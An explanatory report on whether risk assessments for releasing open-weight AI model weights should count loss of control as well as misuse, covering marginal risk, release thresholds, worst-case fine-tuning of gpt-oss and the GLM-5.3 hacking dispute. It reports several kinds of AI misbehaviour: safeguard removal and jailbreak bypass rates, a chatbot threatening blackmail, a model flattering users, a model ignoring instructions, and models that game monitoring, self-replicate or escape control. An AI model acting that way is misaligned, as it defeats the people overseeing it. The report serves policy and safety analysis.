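# Loss of control in risk assessments of open-weight AI models

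## Open weights, loss of control and release thresholds

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers and costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, but running the trained model costs far less. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can use the model without further help from the company that made it.

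Most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers withhold the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences. This distinction matters less for assessing danger, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

Before a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, someone has to judge whether publication is too dangerous. The danger could come from misuse, where a person deliberately causes harm with the model's help, or from loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Many assessments consider only misuse. It is not obvious whether including loss of control would change the verdict, or in which direction. That depends on what people gain access to when the weights are published.

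### What a downloader can do

Companies that keep their weights private usually sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers and receive answers. Because the model stays on those servers, the company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns, and close accounts.

None of this applies to someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on a private machine, where nobody monitors what happens. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers can ship filters with the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable the filters.

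Some safeguards are built into the model, chiefly training that makes it decline harmful requests. These are only slightly harder to remove than a filter. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it, or train it further on a small set of chosen examples, to undo the refusals or strengthen a dangerous skill. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to defeat the fine-tuning defences of the time. Leaving harmful material out of the original training data worked over ten times better in AISI's joint experiments with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. Even so, Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them onerous.

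Closed models differ from open-weight models only in degree on this point. Some companies sell fine-tuning through their APIs, and researchers have used it to break safeguards too. But the company still runs the service and can shut it down.

Developers also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind much of ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can take down the official copy, and hosting sites can remove others, which AISI thinks would slow the spread, but copies already on private disks would keep working. The developer can also publish a safer replacement,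 but cannot make anyone switch.

The judgement about risk has to be right before the weights are published, and it has to cover versions of the model that do not exist yet. But open weights also have benefits. Hospitals and firms can run a model without sending sensitive data to a third party, small groups can adapt one to a neglected language, and outside researchers can examine its internals, including for safety work that an API does not permit.

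### What loss of control means

The most widely backed definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped to produce, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An early version of one leading chatbot produced messages threatening to blackmail and hack a user. Nobody intended that output, but the episode does not meet the definition because the developer could still change the chatbot or turn it off.

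Three conditions would have to hold together.

The first is sufficient capabilities. A system would have to be able to hide its actions from its overseers, carry out long plans in messy surroundings, and defeat attempts to stop it. The abilities that Bengio and colleagues list include autonomous replication and adaptation (obtaining computing resources, copying itself and adapting to obstacles without human help) and situational awareness (using information about its own circumstances, such as that it is being tested). Experts do not agree on which combination of abilities would suffice, or at what level. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems fell short, but there have since been some large advances in capability, particularly in hacking.

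The second condition is a harmful propensity, a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that undermine control. A model might be able to copy itself to another server but never do so. The usual worry is misalignment, in which training leaves a model with goals that conflict with what its developers or users want. This can happen because the training signal only approximates the intended goal, or because the model draws the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

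The third is an enabling deployment environment: people would have to put the system somewhere it has, or can gain, the opportunity to do damage. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can reach (the internet, cloud computing accounts), and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to do damage, whereas an agent that manages cloud servers can create new computing resources as part of its normal work.

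All this describes *active* loss of control, in which AI systems act to undermine oversight. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from *passive* loss of control, in which people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for important decisions, that human control erodes even though no system resists it. The passive kind plays little part in decisions about a single model's weights, because it concerns how a whole society uses AI, and closed models could cause it too.

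Experts disagree about active loss of control. Some researchers find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the needed abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree partly about how far capabilities will advance, what propensities models will have and where people will deploy them, so a single capability test is unlikely to settle the question.

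### Who has to intend the harm

Misuse starts with a person who wants to cause harm. That person obtains a model, gets past its safeguards, and uses it to do something they could not otherwise have done, or not as easily. An assessor of misuse therefore studies how many people have the motive, what they already know, and how much uplift the model gives them, meaning how far it improves on the other tools they could use.

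Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm or breaking the law. For example, a developer could train a model that acquires a wrong goal without anyone noticing. A company could then give the model wide permissions because it does useful work, and the model could use those permissions to escape human control. Assessing how much a model would help a criminal does not measure this risk.

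The two chains meet if a person deliberately directs an AI system to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues mention as motives malice, the belief that less human control over AI would be good, and the attachment that some people form to AI systems, which could lead them to lift restrictions for what they regard as ethical reasons. It is very uncertain how common such people are and whether they could succeed.

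This overlap is hard to classify because a person deliberately frees the system, as in misuse, but then cannot regain control of it. Someone who frees an AI out of sympathy may not mean any harm. Open weights also make the clearest difference in this case, because a downloader can supply two of the three conditions for loss of control. They can supply the propensity by fine-tuning or instructing the model, and the environment by choosing where to run it and what to connect it to. The developer still controls the capability of the model it publishes, which is a good reason to center a release decision on capability, even though capability alone is not sufficient for loss of control.

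### Marginal risk and the release threshold

Deciding whether to release a model in light of these worries requires two further terms. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose that a thousand amateurs try each year to break into the computers of small firms, and that forty succeed using search engines and existing models. If a new open-weight model would raise that number to forty-three, its marginal risk is three break-ins a year, even if all forty-three amateurs would use the new model.

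It is sensible to measure the harm a release adds, because withholding the model would prevent only that harm. A known weakness of this measure is that small additions accumulate. If six releases in a row each add three break-ins a year, the yearly total rises from forty to fifty-eight, even though no single release looks alarming. The baseline of existing models also needs care. It includes closed models with the same skills, but their filters and account bans mean an amateur may not be able to get the same help from them.

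A release threshold is the level of capability or risk at which, according to an assessment, a developer should not publish a model's weights. In a hypothetical example, a developer gives its model twenty attempts to rent a server without help, copy itself there and keep the copy running for a week. The developer will keep the weights private if the model succeeds more than once. The model fails all twenty times, but after the developer's own testers fine-tune it for the task, as a determined downloader might, it succeeds four times. The second result is the relevant one for an open-weight release, so under the rule the weights stay private. AISI accordingly calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step.

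It is much harder to say where the threshold should be. Nobody has a reliable way to convert four successes out of twenty into a probability of catastrophe, and Bengio and colleagues list as an open question the level at which models become likely enough to undermine control. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can still release it in stages, giving access to progressively larger groups and watching what happens before deciding whether to release the weights.

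### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Both ideas depend on how capable the best downloadable models are compared with everything else. As of December 2026, the downloadable models are a few months behind, with the exact gap depending on the measure used.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index of AI capability maintained by the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases, so Kimi's rose from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November to 93 days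 on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the figures are best read as a lower bound on the distance to the true frontier.

The gap is longer for hacking skills. Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis with Jaeho Lee for the research group Epoch AI. The leading open-weight model in the analysis was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They add that some scores on the index are based on only a few tests.

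The two analyses differ partly because they ranked different models on different dates. Epoch published its figure before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. The ability being measured also matters. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, shorter than its figure for cybersecurity. A model can also be three months behind in general ability and further behind at hacking because its developer deliberately weakened it there. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before publishing the weights.

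The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One possible explanation is that some developers tune their models to the public tests, knowingly or not.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also seems to depend on the length of the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short, specific hacking tasks. On long simulated attacks, it matched only a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and warns against drawing conclusions about abilities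 other than hacking. The long simulations are still probably more informative about loss of control, because the model has to plan and sustain an attack without human help.

These lags can change. AISI found gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up on its tests. It also noted that two closed models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, and that earlier lags could not show whether open-weight models would follow as quickly. By mid-October, the best open-weight models still scored slightly below both on Epoch's index.

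## Assessments that count only misuse

Assessing misuse requires knowing what a criminal could already get elsewhere, so the gap between open-weight and closed models matters a great deal. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a method for assessing marginal risk. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes marginal risk as a central concept in many analyses, citing their paper.

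### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues were responding to studies that showed only that an open model could do something alarming. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But that information was already on the internet, so the finding alone does not show that the model makes an attack more likely.

They proposed six steps for analysing any particular misuse, and worked through them for two cases. One was the use of AI to find vulnerabilities (security flaws) in software automatically:

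1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources. Here the attackers range from individual hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which bombard a program with unexpected inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first, and many firms pay outsiders to report flaws.
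4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, because a company cannot easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same thing.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to widen the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool.
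6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But the method does not automatically favour release, because they found a substantial marginal risk in their other case, sexual images made of real people without consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, many such models could run on a phone, and there were already documented victims.

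Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show by itself that open models add risk.

The framework contains no release threshold. Kapoor and colleagues state that it is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not account for the downsides of withholding a model. It also leaves out risks that nobody has thought of. It does imply that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to withhold weights, who should name a misuse and show that the release would add harm that defences cannot handle.

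The framework excludes loss of control because Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of "intentional misuse". In a footnote they mention existential risk from "speculative AI takeover scenarios, which we do not consider here", but they give no reason beyond the word "speculative". The framework's first step, which involves describing a malicious actor, would also be hard to complete for an AI system that escapes control without anyone wanting it to.

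### Rules for governments and companies

While Kapoor and colleagues were writing, the US Department of Commerce was preparing a report that President Biden had ordered in October 2023 on widely available model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published it in July 2024. The NTIA also looked at marginal risk, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It therefore recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for now and set up a programme to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the risks grew.

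This puts the threshold at some unspecified future point. Zhang notes that the NTIA and AISI both recognise restricting open release as one of the strongest available safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it.

The NTIA's position on autonomy is less clear than that of Kapoor and colleagues. Biden's order defined the models in question partly by their potential to help with weapons and cyberattacks and to evade human control through deception. Loss of control was therefore within the scope of the NTIA report, but its analysis of public safety concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks.

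The February 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* had a much more definite rule. It covered two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and listed catastrophic outcomes in each. If a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one of these outcomes, and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop developing it. If the model gave significant uplift but not enough to carry out the whole attack, Meta would keep it inside the company. Below that level, Meta could release it.

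The word "uniquely" in Meta's 2025 rules limits them to marginal risk, because a model that only matches existing tools would not count. Loss of control was not one of the domains. The rules treated autonomy as something an attacker could use, and one of the listed outcomes was the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network from start to finish. Meta has since published a 2026 version, which Zhang cites among the policies with capability thresholds, so the 2025 rules are better read as an example of a misuse-only threshold than as Meta's current policy.

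### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out a much more demanding test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually reported only how often the released version of an open-weight model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's researchers instead used malicious fine-tuning to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could.

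"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. To estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do, the researchers used OpenAI's own best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

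OpenAI researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it for two kinds of harm. For biology, they taught it to research with a web browser and trained it on specialist datasets. These included laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

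Interpreting the results required two comparisons. One was with the leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The other was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability in both domains. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could otherwise get.

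| Test | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | One point above o3, and comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below human experts, but slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | Below o3, level with the open-weight models, above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Below o3, clearly above the open-weight models |
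| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar to o3, and about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Below o3, with no clear gain from the fine-tuning |
| Simulated network attacks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

Fine-tuning substantially improved the biology results, partly because the model had stopped refusing, but the hacking results barely changed. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching through downloaded source code could perhaps make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

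"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The paper states that the final decision involved more than these scores, but it fairly clearly implies that OpenAI could release a model if its worst-case version stayed below High in biology and cybersecurity and added little to existing open-weight models.

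The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way. But they may also have missed the worst case. Their datasets were small, their software for running the model was simple, and their hacking exercises included no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

An open-weight model can also add a small amount of risk to a level that is already high. Zhang notes that the best models on the test of tacit biological knowledge, both open and closed, scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues share the concern and recommend looking at absolute as well as marginal risk, because small additions could accumulate until open-weight models reach High.

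### What OpenAI did about self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks AI self-improvement as a third category alongside biology and cybersecurity. This category covers how far a model could speed up AI research. Self-improvement is one of the main ways AI development might advance faster than humans can oversee it, though it is not the same as loss of control.

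Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning for self-improvement because they judged that the model was "not close to high capability" in this category and that a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI did test the unmodified model, and the gpt-oss model card reported that it fell short of High in all three categories. But that test covered only the released version, and Wallace and colleagues criticise this kind of test in other developers' work.

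The hacking experiments give some indirect support to their second reason. The model failed mostly because of weak general skills rather than a lack of security knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, misread tool output, and gave up on promising approaches, and specialised training helped little. A model with these weaknesses would also struggle to keep itself running on rented servers or carry out a long research project. Leaving out self-improvement was therefore reasonable for gpt-oss, but it would be much harder to defend for a model that can work for a day without supervision.

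### Describing the attacker

Wallace and colleagues specified their attacker's skills and budget. Zhang argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated or inconsistent, which makes their results hard to compare. These assumptions matter because a model that is no help to a state weapons programme might still help an amateur a great deal.

As a remedy, Zhang proposes describing each attacker before testing begins, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. This is the most precise form of the misuse approach. An evaluator can recruit volunteers who match the description, give half of them the model, and compare the two groups' results.

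The approach is still limited by what testing can show. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A rule that permits release only after a clear negative result may therefore become impossible to satisfy, even if it covers only misuse.

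Zhang covers only weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking, on the grounds that these threats are the most prominent in the literature. Zhang leaves for future work the question of how much risk is acceptable.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The hacking results for gpt-oss were reassuring in August 2025, but a year later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model whose results were not. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which also requires a model to write working exploits.

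Z.ai delayed publishing the weights. Its announcement, which traeai reproduces in part, acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and promised a staged release, with selected security partners evaluating the model first. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later under the permissive MIT licence.

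Z.ai implicitly applied a threshold for delaying public release, treating the model as dangerous enough to give to defenders first but not dangerous enough to withhold from the public permanently. The company's wider risk framework, written with Concordia AI, also covers loss of control, but its stated reason for this delay was that the model could help attackers as well as defenders. Z.ai also added protections, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, though anyone who downloads the model could leave these out.

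A month after GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero.

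The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. The step from zero to 4%, which Anthropic interprets as crossing a threshold, could also be due to chance, though this is less likely. In a less formal but more striking test, one researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

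Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Fasano and colleagues also tested the model's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, and added that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities. This is a marginal-risk argument about misuse. GLM-5.3 gives criminals access to help that they could not freely get from Mythos Preview or easily get from a filtered model.

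Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, a recent preprint found that no current method of making open models tamper-resistant withstands every attack. If better refusal training would only have raised the attacker's costs somewhat, then the complaint about safeguards is really an objection to publishing weights at this level of hacking ability at all, at least until defenders have had time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say Mythos Preview was restricted to give defenders that time, and report that those with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

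### Whether the predicted attacks happened

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher and prominent advocate of open models, argued on 6 October that the case for banning such models was weaker because the weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to them. The fourth step of the marginal-risk framework calls for this evidence, but a month is not long, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

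By the end of October, Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But disclosures can come from defenders as well as attackers, and from closed models as well as open ones. They show that AI has changed cybersecurity, but not how much of the change is due to GLM-5.3.

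There is also some evidence that open models have benefits. According to Newsroom America, the AI company Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a hack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July, because its questions about it had triggered the security filters on closed models. An assessment that counts only what attackers gain would miss this benefit.

Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assumptions now look less reliable. Defenders got better tools first, through the restricted release of Mythos Preview, but their lead over people using downloadable models was about five months. That may not be long enough to find and fix the most important flaws, especially in software that nobody actively maintains.

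### Why these assessments leave autonomy out

The most common stated reason for counting only misuse is scope. Kapoor and colleagues set takeover scenarios aside in a footnote, and Zhang chose the two most prominent misuse threats. Both choices are legitimate for a study, but they don't show that the excluded risk is small. Someone who uses such a study to decide whether to release a model needs a separate reason to ignore loss of control.

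OpenAI left self-improvement out because gpt-oss was not capable enough for it to matter. This is the best-supported of the stated reasons, because it refers to a measurement. But it applies only to one model at one time, and a more capable model would need a new test.

A lack of accepted tests probably also helps explain why these assessments leave out loss of control, although neither Kapoor and colleagues nor Wallace and colleagues mention it. OpenAI comes closest to giving this reason in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which lists autonomous replication and adaptation among the "research categories" for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. The marginal-risk method also depends on a record of past attacks and defences. That record goes back decades for hacking but barely exists for AI escape, so it is debatable whether the method can be applied to autonomy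 at all.

The strongest argument for counting only misuse is that a model's hacking ability should become dangerous in human hands before it becomes dangerous on its own. None of these documents makes this argument in full, but it fits their priorities. A person directing an AI attack can supply the money, servers and target, notice when the model is stuck, and restart it. A model acting alone would have to do all of this itself. If this argument is right, a strict misuse threshold would stop a release before autonomy became a concern, and a separate test for loss of control would be redundant.

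An assessment that counts only misuse can guard against loss of control only if its misuse threshold stops the release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after two weeks, with hacking ability close to that of a model Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general use. Measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of models already available, can also make later releases easier to justify. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, another model with equal hacking skills would add little misuse risk, even if it were much better at operating without human help.

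A misuse threshold also leaves out a model's own tendencies. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3 by the security research firm Irregular. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. Ignoring instructions is far from loss of control, but it is relevant to whether people could control a more capable successor. Someone assessing only misuse might even count it in the model's favour, because a model that ignores instructions is less useful to a criminal.

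## Reports that cover loss of control but judge openness by misuse

Several widely cited documents discuss loss of control at some length, but their separate discussions of open weights are almost entirely about misuse. Someone who reads only the part on open weights will find a misuse threshold but will not learn whether anyone considered any other kind of threshold.

The most detailed example is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. It states why it excludes loss of control, but then includes it in a footnote.

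### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also chaired, treated loss of control as a distinct risk. But its section on open-weight models said that their risks are "largely related to enabling malicious or misguided use".

Loss of control came up in that section only as one of several flaws that downstream systems could inherit. Developers build many products on a few open-weight models, so a defect in one model can turn up in every product based on it. The defect might be a bias, a weakness to adversarial attacks or, in the case of loss of control, an ability to game monitoring after deployment. The original developer cannot make the firms behind those products install a fix.

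The monitoring example seems more serious than the others. A model that can fool its monitors has one of the abilities that active loss of control requires. If a thousand firms build on that model, their monitoring could fail in the same way at the same time, even if no user is malicious. The 2025 edition therefore briefly described how open release might add to loss of control, but presented this as a product-quality problem.

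The same section warned that someone must decide how much risk is tolerable before measuring marginal risk. Marginal risk alone cannot show whether the total is acceptable. Suppose a government will accept at most a 2% yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a major hospital. Existing models put the chance at 1.9%, and a new open-weight model would add 0.2 percentage points, taking the total over the limit. If nobody had set the limit in advance, the developer could call the 0.2 points negligible and release the model.

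This warning also applies to loss of control, though the starting point is different. If no existing model can keep itself running against human opposition, the first one that can would add nearly all of the risk, and a marginal measure would show that large increase. Later models with the same ability would appear to add little, as with hacking skills after GLM-5.3, even though the total risk had become serious.

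Section 3.4 of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* returns to open weights. It describes steps developers can take before release, including giving auditors full access to the model and releasing it to progressively larger groups, so that people find flaws before the weights are widely available. It also raises the concern that small increases in risk add up over successive releases, but notes that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Both the audits and the staged release could reveal a model that evades oversight, but only if the auditors look for that.

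The section does not give a numerical threshold, such as a test score or a probability of disaster, above which developers should withhold weights. A developer could follow everything in the section and still not know when to withhold them. This omission fits the document's purpose, which is to summarise research for policymakers, not to recommend policies.

Loss of control gets only a passing cross-reference there. Elsewhere in the same volume, Bengio and colleagues list an enabling deployment environment as one of the conditions for loss of control. A developer that publishes weights gives up control over that environment, so the two discussions are related, but the volume doesn't connect them.

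A synthesis also depends on existing research. Most work on the dangers of open weights, such as the papers by Kapoor et al. and Wallace et al., studies misuse. The near absence of loss of control from the open-weight section is therefore only weak evidence that openness doesn't affect that risk.

### The Singapore Consensus

Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities alongside the International AI Safety Report as a statement of scientific consensus. The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes.

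Its guide for policymakers has separate entries on open-weight models and loss of control. The entry on open weights describes managing their misuse as a shared international interest. It recommends research on testing for worst-case misuse, filtering training data, making models unlearn dangerous skills, and tracing harmful models to their origin. It also recommends work on society's ability to withstand attacks, since prevention may fail once weights are public.

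The entry on loss of control is about automated AI development inside companies. Developers increasingly use AI systems to carry out their own safety and oversight work, so people may struggle to check whether those systems are trustworthy. The priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways for outside authorities to find out which powerful systems a company uses internally. The entry also calls for clear red lines that testers can apply in practice, which suggests the contributors did not think adequate ones existed yet.

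A sensible reason for this division is that a company can use a new model internally long before releasing it, and can give it access to the code and computers used to build the next one. If people lost control of the model at that stage, whether the company later released its weights would make little difference.

But the division does not hold throughout the Singapore Consensus. Its section on assessing loss of control says people could also cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. The section cites Conway and Moltbook, two projects involving AI agents, as early signs, and says existing agents can earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. It reports a fear among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". It also recommends continuously studying and monitoring models with hacking abilities like those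 of Claude Mythos, in case they come to power such agents.

Nobody can monitor downloaded models in this way. Yet the Singapore Consensus also expects hacking ability at this level to spread, in some cases through open models, and to disrupt cybersecurity within months. GLM-5.3 came close to that level soon afterwards.

Together, these passages describe how open weights could contribute to loss of control. Someone could download a model that is very good at hacking, give it a goal and a source of income, and leave it to run on its own, and no company could switch it off. The contributors described each part of this scenario but did not include it in their priorities for open-weight models. They did stress that current models were not capable enough for loss of control, and that experiments so far had tested only separate components, such as replication or resistance to being shut down.

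These documents are not independent judgements, because some of the same people worked on them. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Reports and sat on the steering committee in Singapore. Brian Tse of Concordia AI was also on that committee, and his colleague Oskar Galeev was a lead writer there. Tse and Galeev then worked on the framework with Z.ai, and Stephen Casper, another lead writer in Singapore, gave feedback on it. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes agreement between the documents weaker evidence of expert opinion in general.

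### Rules for open-weight developers

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai comes much closer to practical guidance for developers. It accompanies the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026. Many procedures in Framework 2.0 rely on the developer's ability to restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it. Tse and colleagues go through each stage of risk management, from identifying risks to governance, and adapt the procedures that no longer work when the weights are public.

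They limit the rules to open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous domains approach or match the best available, to avoid burdening the much larger number of ordinary open models.

The risks they identify are misuse and accidents. They note that although anyone can download a model, the largest ones need so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the people best able to misuse them directly are well resourced. However, one such group could remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users could then download and run.

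Accidents can happen without bad intent. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on harmless customer service records and unknowingly weaken its safety training. The 2025 International AI Safety Report also describes how flaws can spread from one base model to many products.

### The four dimensions

To decide how cautious a threshold should be, Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions:

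- *Deployment environment* is where and how people use the model, including what oversight exists. One downloader may put the model in a hospital and another may use it for an unregulated hobby project.
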